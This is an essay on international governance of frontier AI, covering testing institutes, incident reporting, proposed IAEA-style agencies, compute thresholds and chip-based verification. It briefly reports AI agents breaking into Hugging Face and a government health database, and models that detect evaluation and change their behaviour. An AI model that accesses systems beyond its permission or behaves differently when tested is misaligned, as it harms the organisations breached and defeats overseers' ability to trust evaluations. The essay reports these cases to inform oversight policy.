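Several governments have set up technical institutes to test frontier AI. In 2024 Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Union linked theirs in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name suits an American government that dislikes talk of global AI safety rules, and it describes the network's work fairly accurately.

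The network's members run the same tests and compare the results. The network doesn't write rules or judge governments. In an early exercise in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open models, partly to learn how much small differences in method affect the results. Verification would depend on this knowledge, because if two inspectors tested the same model and reached different conclusions, an accused party would cite whichever one suited it.

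These institutes also have access to unreleased models, which the UN lacks. The British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, under voluntary agreements that either company could have refused. China was not among the network's founders, but Chinese researchers have set up a counterpart organisation. Joint tests of an open model would be one of the easiest ways to involve China, because they would reveal no secrets from either country.

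### Incident reporting without a new treaty

Few measures have as much support as incident reporting. All four speakers at the September session asked for it in some form, as did Guterres. The Paris Call's signers have promised shared alerts. The United States agreed to a channel with China in the same week that it told the Security Council to stay out of AI governance. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that national rules cannot contain, and gave incident monitoring as an example.

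A useful report on the July attack might contain what other companies would need to know: which safeguards had failed, how the agents had communicated and which weaknesses they had used to get into Hugging Face. Full traces would provide all of this, but they might also contain customers' data and a working method of attack. A developer could send the complete record to a few institutes and publish a summary for everyone else. The need for such reports was clear on the day of the September session, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

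Each forum could take on part of the work under its current mandate. The Scientific Panel could publish a definition and a standard form as one of its briefs, and governments could endorse them at the Dialogue in May 2027. The institutes could receive the technical records and check whether other models behave in the same way. The Paris Call's signers could set a deadline for alerts, perhaps 72 hours. Washington and Beijing could hold practice calls and name the officials who will respond on the channel. The Security Council's expert group could ask for regular briefings on the most serious cases.

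Nuclear power offers an encouraging precedent for sharing incident reports. Since the early 1980s, states with nuclear power plants have shared reports of unusual events through a voluntary system run by the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries. The reports stay among the participants, which makes candour easier. An accident at one plant also damages public trust in all of them, so every operator gains when the others learn from it. AI companies may have less reason to share, because they may see a rival's accident as an opportunity.

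A voluntary system would also miss the worst cases most often, because reporting a break-in exposes a company to lawsuits and new rules, while reporting a harmless error carries almost no risk. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, the temptation to cheat is greatest where a report would be most valuable, and none of these forums can penalize a company for failing to report.

The European Union can share some of what it learns about serious AI incidents with other countries. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the European Commission, which can fine those that don't. The Act's confidentiality rules would restrict what the Commission could share, but it could still publish regular summaries without naming the companies. Countries outside the EU would then learn from incidents that they have no right to hear about under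 their own laws.

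## Proposals for an international AI agency

Outside the European Union, no international body has the right to inspect an AI developer. Since 2023, AI executives, UN officials and researchers have repeatedly proposed an international AI agency, usually modelled on the IAEA. The proposals range from an office that publishes test methods to an authority that could stop the largest training runs.

### From OpenAI's 2023 proposal to the 21-country call

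OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency they proposed would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how companies used the results. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, called for an AI safety body the same month. In June António Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but pointed out that only governments could create one. The United Nations advisory body on AI considered the idea in its 2024 report but decided not to recommend it yet.

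Sam Altman of OpenAI returned to the IAEA comparison at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, saying the world might need a similar body with the ability to "rapidly respond to changing circumstances", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation*. The United States endorsed the summit's non-binding declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while still opposing formal global structures.

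The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), citing Bloomberg, describes a later OpenAI proposal for a body led by the United States with China as a member. It would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. Its reported functions do not include the powers to inspect and restrict that were central to OpenAI's 2023 plan. The United States and China might be more likely to join a body like this, but it would have much less power over OpenAI.

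In July Altman called for a "simple framework" led by the United States, in an article that did not mention the UN. Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall, who had both worked on the UN advisory body, replied four days later in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026). They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a shared evidence base, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments build up their regulators. It would not license every model. They would start with a coalition of willing states, including Britain, India, Japan and the Gulf states, so that the United States and China could not hold up the work.

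The comparison with nuclear weapons came up again in September, when a diplomat standing to succeed Guterres called on governments to regulate AI in the same way (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). The diplomat warned that a third world war would also involve AI (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026). The comparison is less clear than it sounds, because IAEA inspectors monitor civil nuclear activities and no agency regulates the arsenals of the nuclear-armed states. Hickok and colleagues call the choice of the next Secretary-General critical for AI governance, but the next Secretary-General, like Guterres, will depend on member states to create an agency.

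Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) made a broader case the day after the candidate spoke, arguing in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a member of The Elders, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW while it was removing Syria's declared chemical weapons.

Governments then took up the idea on 22 September, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI passed agreed levels of capability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore among the signatories. The United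 States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. The statement echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global body, according to Hallas (2026), in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. China has its own plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* mentions in arguing for a system centred on the UN.

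### Seven models for an AI institution

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted existing proposals into seven models. The table pairs each model with its closest counterpart, either created by governments or only proposed.

| Model | Main work | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Agree on the evidence | UN Scientific Panel |
| Political consensus and norms | Debate and adopt principles | UN Global Dialogue, REAIM summits |
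| Coordination of policy and regulation | Bring national rules into line | Certification of national regulators (proposed) |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Monitor, license or forbid | Data-centre inspectorate, cap on training (proposed) |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Prepare for crises and contain them | US–China incident channel |
| Joint research | Pool money and scientists | Joint laboratory (proposed) |
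| Distribution of benefits and access | Share the technology | Regional pools of AI chips (proposed) |

One organisation can follow several models. The IAEA, for example, both enforces safeguards and distributes benefits. Chesterman and Hall's agency would gather evidence, coordinate rules and help poorer states, but it would enforce very little. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds doubt in many of them that any single institution can serve as a template. Some predict a patchwork of overlapping bodies, roughly like the one that already exists.

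### An inspectorate for large data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives a detailed plan for an inspectorate. The plan starts with national law. A company planning a training run above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ operations, would first send its government a risk assessment. It would protect the model's weights from theft and let auditors see how its largest data centres were being used. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and the regulator could block its release.

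An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country's regulator was doing its job. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the existing network of AI institutes. The institutes would run tests together, agree on safeguards, start to monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also promote research and share the benefits of the technology, which would give countries without large data centres a reason to join.

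The penalty would come from a separate Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar states from importing the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. Every chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would check at random that chips were where their owners said. Belfield points out that many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore cut off a country's supply without a vote in the Security Council.

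### Certified regulators and trade limits

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify countries whose laws and enforcement met them. National regulators would inspect companies. Members would pass laws banning imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The plan draws on the Financial Action Task Force and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping.

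Foreign inspectors would not need to enter a company's offices, so the plan puts fewer trade secrets at risk than Belfield's. The import ban is the plan's weak point. Engineers use AI to design cars, write software and plan deliveries, and a customs officer inspecting a car could not tell which model had helped to build it. An export ban on chips would be much easier to enforce because officials can identify the product. The organisation would also have to decide whether to refuse certification to the United States, which the Task Force has never put on its grey list.

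### A cap on training, or one shared laboratory

Some researchers want a treaty that would forbid the most dangerous AI development. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button" to stop any training run above an agreed size. Manufacturers would build limits into the chips, such as a cap on total operations or a lock that needs a valid licence. Sellers would check their customers' identities, as banks do, and governments would limit exports and perhaps production.

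Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the system to income tax. Built-in limits prevent offences, like tax that an employer withholds before paying wages. Audits come later, and regulators could then seize chips or fine the data centre. The researchers admit that some of the hardware is not ready and that governments may not want to use it.

A cap could also demand a great deal. Proposals often mention 10²⁵ operations as a threshold for closer scrutiny. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used twice that. If a treaty made 10²⁵ a ceiling, no government could train a new model at a scale that an American company reached years ago. Such a limit would make sense to a government that already considered today's systems too dangerous. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty would be extremely deep, and the reward for cheating would be correspondingly large.

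The last design would move frontier training into a joint laboratory. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies that would begin with a pilot project, grow if the pilot went well, take in the remaining frontier projects and later seek agreements with adversaries. The partners would share the cost of training, which only the richest companies and states may soon be able to afford alone, and one site is easier to guard than ten.

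Rivals have a historical reason to distrust such a project. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it, and a study that Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. China could make the same objection to an American-led laboratory, with more justification, because the Baruch Plan at least offered international ownership.

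| Design | Members | Main powers | Trigger | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre inspectorate | States with AI institutes first, then others | Monitor regulators, audit data centres | A training run above a compute threshold | No imports of advanced chips |
| Certification | Any state that meets the standards | Examine national laws and enforcement | A state fails or loses certification | Members stop trade in AI-related goods |
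| Cap on training | States that make or use advanced chips | Limit, track and license chips | A run above the agreed ceiling | Chips lock; regulators seize them or fine the owner |
| Joint laboratory | The United States, allies and companies | Carry out frontier training itself | Any frontier project | Outsiders lose access to chips |

### Which nuclear tools would work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an equivalent for AI of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an AI agency. The paper discusses three of the tools at length, and their ratings depend mainly on whose permission the tools require.

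The most feasible proposal is a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches the web for nuclear keywords, adds new articles, photos and videos twice a day, and tags each with a country and facility. Analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the entries. Krawec suggests a public equivalent that would collect model releases, patents, leaks and shipping records for chips. Independent researchers could build it without asking any government or company. It would miss whatever companies kept secret, but an inspector could use it to spot a contradiction in a company's statement.

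Voluntary declarations get a medium rating. Some states send the IAEA more than the rules require, such as extra trade data or monthly instead of yearly reports. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing a new model's abilities and risks, and the threat of legislation might persuade them to add incident reports and the results of outside audits. But a company would presumably not volunteer information that could halt a profitable release.

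Inventories rate lowest. Nuclear plants list every item of nuclear material for the IAEA, and a data centre could similarly give an agency a confidential list of its chips, servers and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to happen soon, because nobody has the authority to demand the lists. The obstacle is political. Chips are technically easier to account for than plutonium, because an inspector can count them exactly and read their serial numbers.

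Inspectors could also visit AI sites, but they would learn less than they do at nuclear sites. A forbidden training run leaves no trace on a chip comparable to the particles left by uranium enrichment, and the operator can delete the logs. An operator could also cheat without removing any chips, since the same machine can answer customers' questions at one time and train a prohibited model at another. Inspectors would have to establish how the chips had been used, which they could not do by counting them.

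### How many chips a large training run needs

Suppose a treaty requires states to declare any training run of 10²⁶ operations or more. A chip that performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what companies get from an Nvidia H100, would need 2.5×10¹¹ seconds to do the work alone, or about 8,000 years. A company that wants to finish in 90 days has 7.8 million seconds, so

chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4×10¹⁴ × 7.8×10⁶) ≈ 32,000.

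With their servers and cooling, these chips would draw about 45 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts each. A site of that size needs a large grid connection, and satellites can see its cooling equipment. The company could use fewer chips by taking longer, and would need about 8,000 over a full year. Newer chips also reduce the number needed, so a treaty should count computing power as well as chips.

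Inspectors could catch a run this large with surprisingly few checks. Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. Imagine that a treaty has taken 100,000 chips at one site out of use, and the operator secretly trains a model on a share f of them. After n random checks,

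chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the operator uses 32,000 chips, or 32 per cent of the total, eight checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one chip in use. This method works only for chips that should be idle. In an ordinary commercial data centre nearly all chips are busy, so inspectors would need trustworthy records of what each job was.

### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

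Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their range ran from five to fourteen months, and progress since then has probably been faster. If the halving time is h months, the compute needed after t months is

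C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/h).

The next table applies the eight-month figure to the same 90-day run and the same site of 100,000 idle chips.

| Years after the treaty | Operations for the same capability | Chips for 90 days | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 8 |
| 2 | 1.25×10²⁵ | 4,000 | 74 |
| 4 | 1.6×10²⁴ | 500 | about 600 |

After two years, a company could use an eighth of the compute to train a model as capable as the one that worried the negotiators, and would not have to declare it. The estimate is quite uncertain, and at the ends of Epoch AI's range the two-year figure would be about 1,200 or 9,800 chips instead of 4,000.

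Six hundred electronic checks would still cost little. The greater difficulty is that someone with 500 chips would not need a declared site. The chips would draw about 0.7 megawatts, no more than many factories use, and could sit in an ordinary warehouse. The agency would then depend on tracking every chip from the factory onwards, because satellites and electricity bills would reveal little.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure that the compute used for top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest model reaches today would be twenty times too low to single out the largest model in two years. Belfield therefore expects the threshold to rise, so that it continues to cover only a few companies, but Al Ramiah and colleagues want to revise it as training becomes more efficient, which would mean lowering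 it.

A rising compute threshold keeps the agency's workload manageable and its attention on the leading developers. A falling one tracks a fixed level of danger, but would eventually cover universities and small companies. An agency could use two thresholds, requiring full inspection above the higher one and a simple declaration above the lower. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given test score with less compute than before. The European Commission can already update its own thresholds without a new law.

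Even a well-adjusted threshold would miss some advances, because companies now improve results by letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training doesn't count. Belfield concedes that the approach becomes much less attractive if algorithms improve sharply or if companies learn to spread training across many sites.

### Copied software and military secrets

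Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the news site Lenta.ru in October 2026 that an IAEA for AI was unlikely. He said calls for a comprehensive ban were politically understandable, but verifying one was "technically practically impossible". The most advanced work may be secret, the technology has huge numbers of users, and developers can build it into almost any system. Russia has opposed binding rules on military AI, so this conclusion suits Moscow, but many Western critics agree with much of it. Writing for the London institute Chatham House in 2023, Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis argued that the nuclear model would not work for AI.

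Belfield proposes inspecting chips, because software is easy to copy but training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that very few companies can make. A 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, which Hatz reviews, concludes that this could reduce the problem to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before. The approach works much better for monitoring how models are trained than how they are used. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and inspectors cannot recall copies of a model's weights once a company has published them or a thief has stolen them. Belfield noted in 2024 that no company had security good enough to stop professional criminals reliably, let alone a hostile state.

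Military secrecy is harder to overcome. The plan by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into an army data centre and tell inspectors that it was outside their remit. The nuclear system has the same gap for the five recognised nuclear powers, but it was mainly meant to restrain other states. The gap would matter more for AI, because the two countries with the leading companies also have two of the most powerful armies.

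Monitoring could in principle avoid revealing secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Miles Brundage (formerly of OpenAI) and others, describes six layers of checks, including security features inside chips, separate devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. As with nuclear safeguards, a cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But engineers have not yet built or seriously tested much of this equipment, and an army would need to trust that a foreign monitoring device was not also being used to spy on it.

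Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to weights and training logs doesn't solve this. Nuclear inspectors never faced this problem, because plutonium doesn't change when it is inspected. An agency that approved models based on test results could therefore unknowingly certify a dangerous one. Chip counts and records of past incidents don't have this weakness, so they would be useful even to an agency that mainly ran tests.

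### Agreement, company influence and speed

Critics also say that governments do not agree on how dangerous AI is. After Hiroshima everybody knew what an atomic bomb could do, while experts still argue about whether AI could cause a comparable disaster. Hatz counts Akash Wasil among these critics. But knowledge of the danger did not produce international control in the 1940s. The Baruch Plan failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. According to a study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing may likewise depend more on a shared interest than on agreement about the risks.

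Hatz concludes that nuclear history is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts, warnings and examples of ambitious plans that governments took seriously. That seems right, though the review's selection criteria made this conclusion likely. It left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or make recommendations for AI, which probably excluded some writers who think the comparison is useless.

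The companies might also come to control their own inspectors. They employ many of the people who understand frontier models, and OpenAI has proposed several versions of the body that would oversee it. Chesterman and Hall want companies to take part in the discussion without controlling it, and argue that the main conflict is between public authority and private power, more than between East and West. An agency could protect itself by accepting funding only from governments and never relying on a company's figures alone. The IAEA compares what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what other sources report, and Krawec recommends using the same three kinds of information for AI.

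Belfield accepts that these institutions may take years or decades to build. The IAEA's Statute took effect in 1957, less than four years after President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, but inspections of all a country's peaceful nuclear material only became standard in the 1970s. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls more than thirtyfold in less than four years. Starting with a coalition, as Chesterman and Hall suggest, would save time, but the agency's founders might have few frontier developers to inspect.

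### Punishing a state that breaks the rules

According to Hatz, Wasil's other main criticism is that the IAEA has struggled to enforce its findings, as with North Korea. If an AI agency relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto action.

A ban on chip exports would avoid the veto. If a country buys all its advanced chips abroad, a ban would make its AI industry fall behind within a few years, but such a country is unlikely to be training the most dangerous models. The threat of a ban is weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and it is weakening against China, which is developing its own. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, whose contributors come largely from Chinese institutions, argues that export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and may cause the countries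 that impose them to lose their lead. China would presumably see a chip agreement run by American allies as an extension of the controls it already faces.

Fear of each other might restrain the two leading powers. Hatz describes a proposal called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power would deter the other from racing to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage its data centres. The powers would not need an agency to carry out the threat, but an agency could make a mistaken attack less likely. If satellites showed a huge new data centre in Inner Mongolia or Texas, inspectors could confirm that it was running declared work before a rival decided to attack it. But the inspectors would also have a list of each site's location, chips and power supply, and either government could refuse them entry for the reason Iran now gives the IAEA, that the information might guide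 the next strike.
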